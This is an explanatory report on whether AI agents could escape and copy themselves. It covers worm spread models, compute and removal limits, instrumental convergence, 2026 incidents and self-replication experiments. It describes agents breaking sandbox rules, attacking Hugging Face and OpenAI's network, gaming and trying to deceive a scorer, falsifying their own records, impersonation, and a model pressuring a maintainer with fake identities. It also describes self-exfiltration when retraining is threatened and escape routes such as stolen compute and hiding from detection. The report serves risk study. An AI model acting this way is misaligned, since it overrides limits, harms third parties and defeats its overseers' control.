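Small changes near the threshold have large effects. If owners take an average of five days to clean an infected device, the AI reaches two million devices in a little over a year, but if they take four days, it dies out.

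Chance also matters while there are only a few copies, because they may all disappear before they reproduce. If owners clean devices at random times, after ten days on average, a population that starts on one device has about a 43% chance of dying out. If it starts on ten devices, the chance is about 0.02%. A model that many people can set loose is therefore more likely to keep spreading than one that escapes as a single copy.

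The average can also hide a group of neglected devices. Suppose owners clean nine out of ten infected devices after one day on average, but nobody ever cleans the tenth. The neglected devices keep producing copies, and the population doubles roughly every 24 days. Cleaning the other devices faster can't stop this growth, because the neglected ones sustain it by themselves.

Growth must eventually slow because the AI can enter and run on only so many devices. If cleaned devices can be reinfected and clean-up takes ten days, the population in this example levels off at about 57% of suitable devices. If cleaning a device also fixes the flaw that let the AI in, the AI can't re-enter the same way, and the outbreak eventually runs out of devices to infect. An AI that could find new flaws might make those devices vulnerable again, which is why the ability to adapt matters so much in METR's model.

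### What earlier worms did

The best available measurements of self-copying software in the wild come from worms, although none of the worms compared here carried an AI model. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives doubling times for Code Red and Slammer, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis and colleagues, 2017) measures Mirai. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) collects estimates of how many machines Code Red, Slammer, Conficker and other major worms infected.

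| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected | What ended or outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | no good measurement | about 6,000, by a rough guess | administrators shared fixes within days |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | about 360,000 | its code told it to stop spreading on a set date, but it resumed the next month |
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | more than 75,000 | network operators blocked its traffic |
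| Conficker (2008) | no good measurement | about 10 million | defenders cut off its operators, but many machines stayed infected for years |
| Mirai (2016) | 75 minutes | about 600,000 at its peak | police caught its creators, but others adapted its published code |

The Slammer worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. To shrink the outbreak early on, defenders would have had to clean the average infected machine within about twelve seconds. But Slammer quickly ran out of new machines to infect, its traffic clogged the networks it used, and restarting a machine removed it. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited six months earlier, so machines with the fix were never at risk.

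An AI that doubled every three days would spread almost 60 times more slowly than Mirai did at first. To make the Mirai botnet shrink, defenders would have had to clean each infected device within 108 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 days for the AI. The extra time would help defenders if somebody noticed the infection and knew how to remove it.

Speed did not determine how long a worm lasted. The Morris worm attracted attention because it often reinfected the same machines until they became too slow to use. Mirai spread among cameras, home routers and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the worm could return within minutes if the owner had not changed the password.

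Conficker lasted longest relative to the effort people made to stop it. In 2009, a coalition of companies and researchers took control of the internet addresses it used to receive commands, so its operators could no longer send it any. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that six years later, after its operators had abandoned it, Conficker was still on nearly a million machines, and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

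The number of machines infected is a poor predictor of the damage. According to Halstead and Righetti, Conficker's operators never used their ten million machines for a major attack because they feared prosecution. The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected about 230,000 machines and caused roughly $1 billion in damage, even though a researcher found an accidental off switch in its code that halted it after seven hours. NotPetya, released the same year, infected about 670,000 machines and caused roughly $10 billion in damage.

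Large worm outbreaks have become rare since 2005. Halstead and Righetti attribute this mainly to better security, including email filters and regular software updates. When Microsoft changed the default update settings for Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. WannaCry and NotPetya got past these defenses with powerful attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and an outside group had leaked.

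Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to launching another damaging worm is developing such tools. AI models became much better at this work in 2026, so the long decline in worms is a poor guide to what a capable AI could do. An AI worm might also switch to a different flaw when defenders fixed the first. Researchers reported on CleverHans, a computer security research site, that an experimental prototype did this. But defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, and they can update millions of devices at once if the manufacturer still supports them.

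### How much hardware would it need?

The most direct objection to forecasts of spreading AI is that the strongest models are too large to run in most places. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that today's smart models "require massive data centers just to run them" and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

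AI chips are scarce, but one copy of a model needs fewer of them than the objection implies. Companies need huge data centres to train their models and to serve millions of customers at once. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, while a cluster of a few can run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte (a trillion bytes), which could fit on 13 chips with 80 billion bytes of memory each. The model's working memory would require a few more chips. The leading closed models may be larger, but their developers don't publish the sizes.

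A group of 13 high-end chips is still rare and expensive. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easier to track. He also warns that the absolute number of chips elsewhere is growing. An AI would need only a tiny share of the world's chips to run, but a great many to compete with a leading AI company.

Large models are also slow to copy. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single message, while a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Moving even hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A data centre's much faster connections would shorten the transfer, but someone is likely to be watching the traffic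 there.

Small models avoid most of these limits. The smallest models that copied themselves in Pan and colleagues' tests had 14 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, a model that size takes up about 7 gigabytes. It fits on many gaming computers and takes less than ten minutes to send over the same connection. But small models are less capable, so they might fail to get into well-defended computers or cope with unexpected problems.

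That weakness may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, partly because developers get more out of smaller models. Thickstun's objection to models spreading among ordinary computers is therefore strong for the best models of 2026, but much weaker for smaller models that might have the same abilities a few years later.

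### Who would pay for the compute?

An ordinary botnet costs its operators little because its programs use only a small part of each hijacked device's capacity. An AI is more expensive to run because it has to process a great deal of data for every decision. Rob T. Lee, of the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, calls this cost "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". He explains in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that a company can monitor and cut off agents that use its commercial model, while attackers who use an open-weight model still have to pay for compute.

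An agent that depends on a company's servers is tightly constrained, but a rogue AI on rented hardware has more freedom. At $2 per chip per hour, 13 chips cost about $228,000 a year. But one copy of the weights can serve many agents at once, because the chips can process their requests together. If it served 50 agents, each would have to earn only about $4,600 a year to cover the rent, and any extra income could pay for expansion.

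An agent able to do skilled remote work could presumably earn much more than that today, but it might not for long. As legitimate companies offer more AI labour, competition should push the price of such work down towards the cost of the compute, leaving little surplus to pay for new copies. Fraud is less exposed to this competition, but it gives victims, banks and police a reason to look for the agent. Lee's objection therefore implies a limit on how fast a population of agents could grow from its own earnings, but doesn't show that it could never grow.

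A rogue AI could avoid paying for compute by stealing it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI might run on outside hardware that it paid for itself, or on hardware whose owners did not know it was there. In either case, he said, its developer could no longer turn it off.

An AI that steals compute instead of paying for it risks having the owner notice and take it back. A company that pays $17,500 a year for each chip is likely to notice when several are busy with unexplained work. The owner of an old television box may never check, but the box can run only a very small model, and slowly. In general, the machines best suited to running a powerful AI are the ones their owners watch most closely.

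### How fast could people remove it?

To hold back an AI that doubles every three days, defenders would have to clean up infected machines within 4.3 days on average. The average Conficker infection lasted about 2.6 years, more than 200 times longer, if the number of infected machines fell steadily from ten million to one million over six years. This comparison somewhat understates how fast defenders could act, because Conficker was doing little visible harm by then and most owners had no reason to hurry. Even a small AI model would put a noticeable load on many devices, and a destructive one would give people a strong reason to act.

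However, some of the places that most need protection cannot act quickly. Ortutay reports that a company like Google could strengthen its defences against such attacks, but schools, hospitals and water treatment systems may take years to update theirs. Some cheap household devices are never updated after they are sold. Unless their owners replace them or internet providers disconnect them, they could keep an outbreak going long after better-run networks had dealt with it.

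An AI could also try to stay hidden. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, suggests that an AI's early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, but that a more capable agent might slow its activity to avoid detection. If it copied itself half as often, its doubling time would rise from three days to six, and each copy would have to survive an average of 8.7 days instead of 4.3 to replace itself. Hiding would therefore help it grow only if copies survived more than twice as long.

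People would probably target the most damaging copies first, as governments do in the *Rogue Replication Timeline*. The copies that lasted longest might then be the ones that attracted the least attention. Like the Conficker worm, they could be a nuisance for years without becoming a catastrophe, unless they later became more capable or someone found a way to direct them.

Keeping the number of copies small is much easier than removing every one. If the AI were extremely dangerous, even a few surviving copies might be unacceptable, because they could multiply again. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND that considers desperate measures, including shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. He warns that even these might not be enough, because some data centres are shielded against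 such pulses.

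## Would an AI try to escape or copy itself?

Money, hardware and slow defenders matter only if an AI starts copying itself. Some theorists argue that almost any capable AI would have a reason to do so. For years they had little evidence beyond reasoning, but in 2026 several AI systems broke into computers that nobody had told them to access.

In this debate, a goal is a result that a system keeps acting to bring about even when circumstances change. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

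### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones because some things are useful for almost any purpose. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that sells shoes could both do more with extra compute, and neither can do anything after someone switches it off. Copying itself could help either one, since a second copy could carry on if someone stopped the first.

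Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version, an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best fits its goal, then nine times out of ten the AI does better by continuing to run.

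That figure holds only if we know nothing about the goal. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they can try to train a model to shut down when asked. The theorem also describes systems that always make the best possible choice, whereas training produces whatever behaviour earned rewards.

The argument also doesn't establish how strong the reason is. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to an AI, and there is a 1% chance that someone will interrupt it. Preventing the interruption is then worth only one point, so the AI should not bother if the effort counts as a two-point loss. But if the AI cannot finish the task by permitted means, it gets no points for following the rules. Any forbidden method that might work then looks better, unless the AI also gives weight to the prohibition.

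### Behaving well until it is strong enough

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. This can happen without any change in the AI's goals. Suppose cooperating gets the AI 60% of what it could gain by taking over, while a failed attempt gets it nothing. It then does better to cooperate until its chance of success rises above 60%.

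Ordinary testing can't rule out that a model is behaving well only until it has a chance to escape. Suppose its developers think there is a 10% chance of this. If the model would pass every test either way, the probability is still 10% after it passes a thousand tests.

However, a treacherous turn is difficult because the AI must have a goal that lasts beyond its current task, judge its own strength accurately and never give itself away. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 1-in-500 chance of acting too soon, the chance that at least one did would be about 86%. Copies of the same model tend to make similar judgements, so the real chance could be lower. Still, the difficulty is a reason to expect clumsy attempts before a competent one, and these would serve as a warning if people noticed them.

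### Do trained models pursue goals like this?

The main objection is that today's models are not the single-minded planners the theory describes. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The result may be a collection of conflicting habits, including refusing harmful requests.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport describes an agent as a loop in which software asks a language model what to do, acts on the answer and reports the result to the model. He considers language models a particularly bad source of plans. He says that systems that plan in other ways, such as Tesla's self-driving software and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, work without any risk of "rogue" activity. But those systems do narrow jobs, and AI companies are building general agents out of language models.

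People who take instrumental convergence seriously reply that training can produce the dangerous behaviour without producing a single-minded planner. If a company rewards agents for finishing long, difficult tasks, it also rewards them for not giving up and for finding ways around obstacles. An agent that usually follows its instructions might then break them when it gets stuck. With tens of thousands of agents running, this would happen often even if each agent did it rarely.

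### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent receives software with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The instructions prohibited other ways of getting the flag. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not allowed to use the open internet or communicate with the other agents.

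About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages anyway, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

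The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent most of the following days looking for ways to fool it, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

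For the tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not use the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its commercial products. It also did not run the monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI used the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT.

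The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters hindered the work, so they used an open-weight model instead.

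OpenAI reported no copy of either model running outside the company. The agents sent commands to other people's computers, while the models ran on hardware OpenAI controlled. Early on July 12, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The attack soon faded, whereas independent copies on other people's machines could have continued it.

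Between July 13 and 19, agents also broke into OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. This may matter more for forecasts of escape than the attack on Hugging Face does, because an AI would have to get into its developer's network to find its own weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to model weights.

### How well the agents fit the theory

The attack supports the claim that difficult tasks can lead agents to gather resources. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. These agents had almost no chance of succeeding within the rules, as in the example where permitted methods earn nothing.

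Wijk and colleagues also looked at why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 66 in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials that might be useful more generally. These counts come from a classification by GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators did not have time to check carefully.

There was less sign of self-preservation. Some agents took part in experiments that broke or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One had a very large computing budget left but judged that its own chances were close to nothing, and wrote "Sacrifice rational". This fits Omohundro's argument that survival is useful only as a means to a goal. But other agents helped their peers with no apparent benefit to their own tasks, which the simple version of the theory does not predict. OpenAI believes the unauthorised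 communication began because agents trained in authorised teamwork carried that behaviour over to situations where they were meant to work alone.

The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on what other agents were doing. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched used the message board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but continued. A few withdrew. When one agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea and the first complied. The average rate at which single agents misbehave would therefore have been a poor guide to what the group did.

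The agents wrote out their plans in text that OpenAI could read, so this was not a treacherous turn. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people. But a human investigator would read the same records. None of the agents tried to alert a person to what was happening.

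People also missed the early warning that clumsy attempts should provide. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and they allowed testing to resume. If overseers fail to act on activity they can already see, an AI would not need to hide it well.

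### Other cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes a simpler case of misbehaviour that it found during its investigation. It had asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a flaw in the testing system, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. This damaged the training because the reward encouraged more cheating. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

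*V and V takes on OpenAI’s long horizon incidents* argues that developers can find and fix many such failures as they would other faults, by testing systematically across the situations an agent might meet. It acknowledges that this would not deal with a model deliberately trying to defeat the tests.

In another case, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board while working on their assigned tasks. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that from May 26 they made some edits under a name almost identical to an administrator's. Evidently, no safeguard kept them from posting on a public website. The known harm was misuse of the site and impersonation. The wiki stored the agents' messages but could not have run the model, so posting there did not put a working copy of the model outside OpenAI's control.

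Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, tested without their usual safeguards against hacking, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. Attacking a real computer because the instructions describe a simulation is a dangerous mistake, but it is weak evidence that a model would try to escape.

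### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had an incident of its own in July. It had asked agents to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

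In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, though it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and AISI reported no copy of a model running elsewhere.

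In some runs, errors in the instructions led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. As with ExploitGym, this may have pushed them towards forbidden methods. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the misbehaviour.

AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It also had no specific instruction not to, because it had not been clear to AISI that models trained to behave well needed one. AISI also warned that a few events under unusual conditions could not show how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

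### Were these agents "rogue"?

Much of the public argument has been about the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside sandboxes with very lax security. He said they communicated because their training had rewarded it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on risk, called the Hugging Face attack negligence, not the work of a super-capable AI going rogue. Newport similarly thinks it "spectacularly negligent" to give agents hacking tools and leave them unmonitored for days. Techdirt objects to the word because calling software rogue treats it like a person and distracts from more important issues.

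OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company ignored early signs, left its monitors off and had, by its own account, probably strengthened the behaviour in training. But the agents had to combine several previously unknown flaws to get out of the sandbox, so it was not simply open. Misra's remark also blurs the difference between what training rewards and what people ask for. The agents' instructions permitted only one way of solving each task, and many wrote that they were going beyond it. Saying "it did what it was trained to do" offers little reassurance if training can teach a model to ignore such limits.

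On the other side, *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, emphasises that no human directed the intrusion. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, goes much further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She thinks that another increase of the same size in the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and her forecast assumes that the trend will continue after companies have seen where it leads.

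Neither side needs to assume that the agents wanted freedom. Anthony Aguirre's scenario, in which an AI moves to outside hardware, requires only that the AI be willing to bend the rules to accomplish its goals. An agent persistent enough to break into another company to pass a test might also copy itself there if that would help it pass.

The Hugging Face agents were not quite "rogue", if that means outside the control of any person or organisation. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, and began ending the remaining runs on the day its security alert went off. But it let them run for eleven days after they set up their main message board, because it did not know what they were doing.

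The practical disagreement is about what would happen at a company that took proper precautions. The hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured suggests that ordinary safeguards help a great deal. If safeguards had reduced the number of attackers by the same factor, about seven of the 700 would have remained. Those seven might never have found one another, or one of them might have found a way in and shared it. Such safeguards will be enough only if they improve at least as fast as the agents' ability to get around them.

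### Spreading without any wish to be free

An AI could copy itself simply because copying helps it do a task, even if nobody asked it to. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a service running at all times. Human engineers often do this by setting up a spare copy on another machine, and an agent that depends on its own model might do the same with the model's weights. An agent with a tight deadline might start more copies of itself to share the work.

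The Hugging Face agents showed how a project can outlast the agents working on it, even when no model weights are moved. The agent that started the main message board had a limited computing budget. When another agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, the first sent it detailed notes, and the second continued the project and went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

Ordinary computer worms spread without having goals. If AI copies ever spread, selection could likewise strengthen their tendency to spread without any plan. Suppose 10 copies in a population of 1,000 carry notes that lead them to double in number every week, while the other 990 keep running but do not reproduce. After ten weeks, there would be 10,240 copies with the notes, about 91% of the population. This would happen only if each new copy received the notes along with the weights.

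The simplest reason an AI might try to copy itself is that a person, such as a criminal building a botnet, told it to. The model would then need only to be able to copy itself and willing to follow the instruction. A company can train its models to refuse and can cut off customers who misuse them, but anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can try to train the refusal away.

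## What have experiments on AI self-replication shown?

Testing whether an AI can copy itself is easier than testing whether it would choose to, because researchers can tell it to copy itself and count how often it succeeds. Since 2024, agents have copied models onto machines they already had access to, then onto machines they first had to hack, and then from one hacked machine to the next. Researchers made part of the task easy in every experiment, so the success rates mean little without knowing which part.

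### Copying onto an open machine

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. They connected each model to software that let it run commands, told it to copy itself and gave it ten tries. Meta's Llama model succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen model nine times. Google and OpenAI had recently judged that their own models were far from being able to do this.

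The job took roughly 30 steps, such as finding files, starting programs and fixing errors. The models did not have to break into anything, and the copies ran on equipment the researchers had provided. Language models were already good at this kind of work, and installing an open-weight model is routine for a programmer, so it would have been more surprising if every good coding model had failed.

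In March 2025 the same group, Pan and colleagues, reported that 11 of 32 AI systems had copied themselves. One built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 70% of its trials. Some systems got around missing software or found ways to survive a shutdown command, and a few copied themselves without an explicit instruction. The share of 11 in 32 depends on which systems the group picked, but the successes came from several families of models, so the ability was not limited to one developer's models.

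### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, breaks self-replication into parts and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new hardware and staying there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly.

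The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families. The scoring was lenient because the model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. With a 7% chance of success on each attempt, a model has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying is realistic for some tasks, such as writing a working program, but a failed attempt to take weights from a company might set off an alarm.

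AISI has also reported results for seven models. They were good at obtaining compute, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They were worse at setting up copies and keeping them running. AISI does not claim that a model able to do every part could also do the whole. A model that succeeded half the time at each of the four kinds of work would complete all four only about 6% of the time, assuming the failures were independent.

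### Copying without an instruction

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. They gave agents control of a cluster, a group of computers whose software can start and stop copies of a program. One job was to keep a service running as demand rose and fell, which an agent could do by starting more copies of itself. Under this kind of pressure, more than half of the 21 models showed a strong tendency to make too many copies of themselves.

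Starting extra copies is a normal way to do that job, and the cluster was there for that purpose. The agents' mistake was starting too many, which is closer to an engineer ordering too many servers than to an escape. The same mistake could still become a problem if an agent had access to more machines than its owner realised.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a closely related experiment. Larger models tended to replicate more than smaller ones from the same family, but some highly capable models stayed entirely within their limits. Models that reasoned explicitly before acting were usually more restrained. Some models were less likely to replicate when resources were scarce, but a threat of shutdown could make them try again even when the researchers had prohibited replication. That last result looks most like self-preservation, although a dramatic threat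 in a test might also act as a hint about the expected behaviour.

Two experiments from 2024 gave similar hints. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that a new model would replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control test. Neither experiment gave models access to their real weights.

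By contrast, AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Some models will copy themselves unprompted if the situation gives them a reason to, but greater ability alone has not led models to try.

### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and self-replication together in May 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* covers more than 1,000 runs. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, find a password, copy a model onto the server and start it. Palisade counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request.

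| Agent | Model it copied | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | a Qwen model | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | a Qwen model | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | a Qwen model | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | itself | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | itself | 58% | 33% |

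The rise from 6% to 81% attracted the most attention, and Live Science quoted an outside expert who considered the trajectory the new part of the work. But Claude Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It moved the weights across in only eight of those runs and got a working model in two. Agents quickly became better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar server. That ability matters for spread, but the targets were too easy to show whether agents had also become better at breaking in.

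Palisade had the Claude agents install an open-weight Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because Claude's own weights were on Anthropic's servers. It did the same with OpenAI's models, whose success rate rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. The highest success rate for a model copying its own weights was also 33%, from a Qwen model that runs on a single data-centre chip costing $1–2 an hour to rent.

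All these rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 runs, so its success rate across all 124 was 7%. The rate that excludes refusals is the relevant one for a criminal who can train them away. Refusals might do more to slow an unmodified model.

Palisade then tested whether the copies could make further copies. Starting from a copy that an earlier agent had set up, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 16 attempts, on average, to make one new copy. If each attempt took an hour, that would be less than a day, so a low success rate alone would not keep the population from growing, provided that targets were plentiful and failures were due to chance rather than a missing skill. The model also refused in 327 of its 421 runs against the third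 target, which would end many chains of copying.

In another test, Palisade rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave the smaller Qwen model one set of instructions on the first machine, and nobody intervened after that. The model broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there, which then attacked the third. Each attack used a different flaw, and the model reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade ended the test with the last copy still running, so the test does not show how long the copies would have survived if someone had tried to remove them.

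The researchers gave each machine one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent always knew where to find its next target. Each target stored a password to the whole machine in a place where real systems rarely keep one. The machines needed expensive chips, which few servers on the internet have. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers that are reachable and vulnerable, but it did not test this.

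In some runs, agents downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. An open-weight model could therefore spread without sending its weights from one victim to the next, but the company hosting the weights could block the downloads.

### A worm that chooses its attacks

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm that used a freely available language model to examine each machine and decide how to attack it. The worm ran the model on hardware it had taken over, so its operators would not have to pay for more compute as it spread. The team tested it on a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and other connected devices. Live Science reported that the worm reached about 62% of the network within a week.

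The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* gives averages from 15 runs. The worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, and its longest line of descent had seven generations. It took about five days to reach half the network, partly because it sent its language model hundreds of requests for each target.

If the worm started on one machine, it doubled about every 30 hours during those five days. The Mirai worm doubled every 75 minutes, so administrators would have much more time to respond to the Toronto worm if they noticed it.

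Every machine in the test had at least one known flaw, so the 62% is a share of vulnerable machines. If only a third of a company's machines had such flaws, a worm that performed equally well would reach about a fifth of the network, or less if the vulnerable machines could not contact one another. The worm also used some infected machines to run its model and others to reach further targets, so 20 infected machines did not necessarily mean 20 working copies of the model.

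David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American and wanted researchers to develop countermeasures as fast as possible. The experiment supports some urgency because it showed that a worm that makes its own choices can work in a laboratory, although a well-maintained network would have given it far fewer options.

### A large model on fifteen TV boxes

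Palisade's copies needed powerful servers, whose owners are likely to monitor them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, studied cheap household devices that almost nobody monitors. They ran several separate experiments, and no single model did everything that real spread would require.

The researchers first tested whether everyday devices could run a useful model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they used 15 Android TV boxes, small computers that plug into a television and cost about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the model they chose, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. They split the model across the boxes, each of which did a small part of the calculation and passed on its result.

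The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事*, reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, so the boxes together produced about 18 words a minute. The researchers had divided the model and set up the boxes themselves, so the result shows that the hardware is sufficient, but not that an AI could find 15 such boxes and assemble them into a working system.

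At that speed, hacking would be very slow. If the model needed 300 requests for each new target (the Toronto worm made hundreds) and wrote 200 tokens per request, the writing alone would take almost two days per target. The model would also have to capture 15 more boxes before it had a second working copy, although identical boxes should be quicker to enter once it had broken into one.

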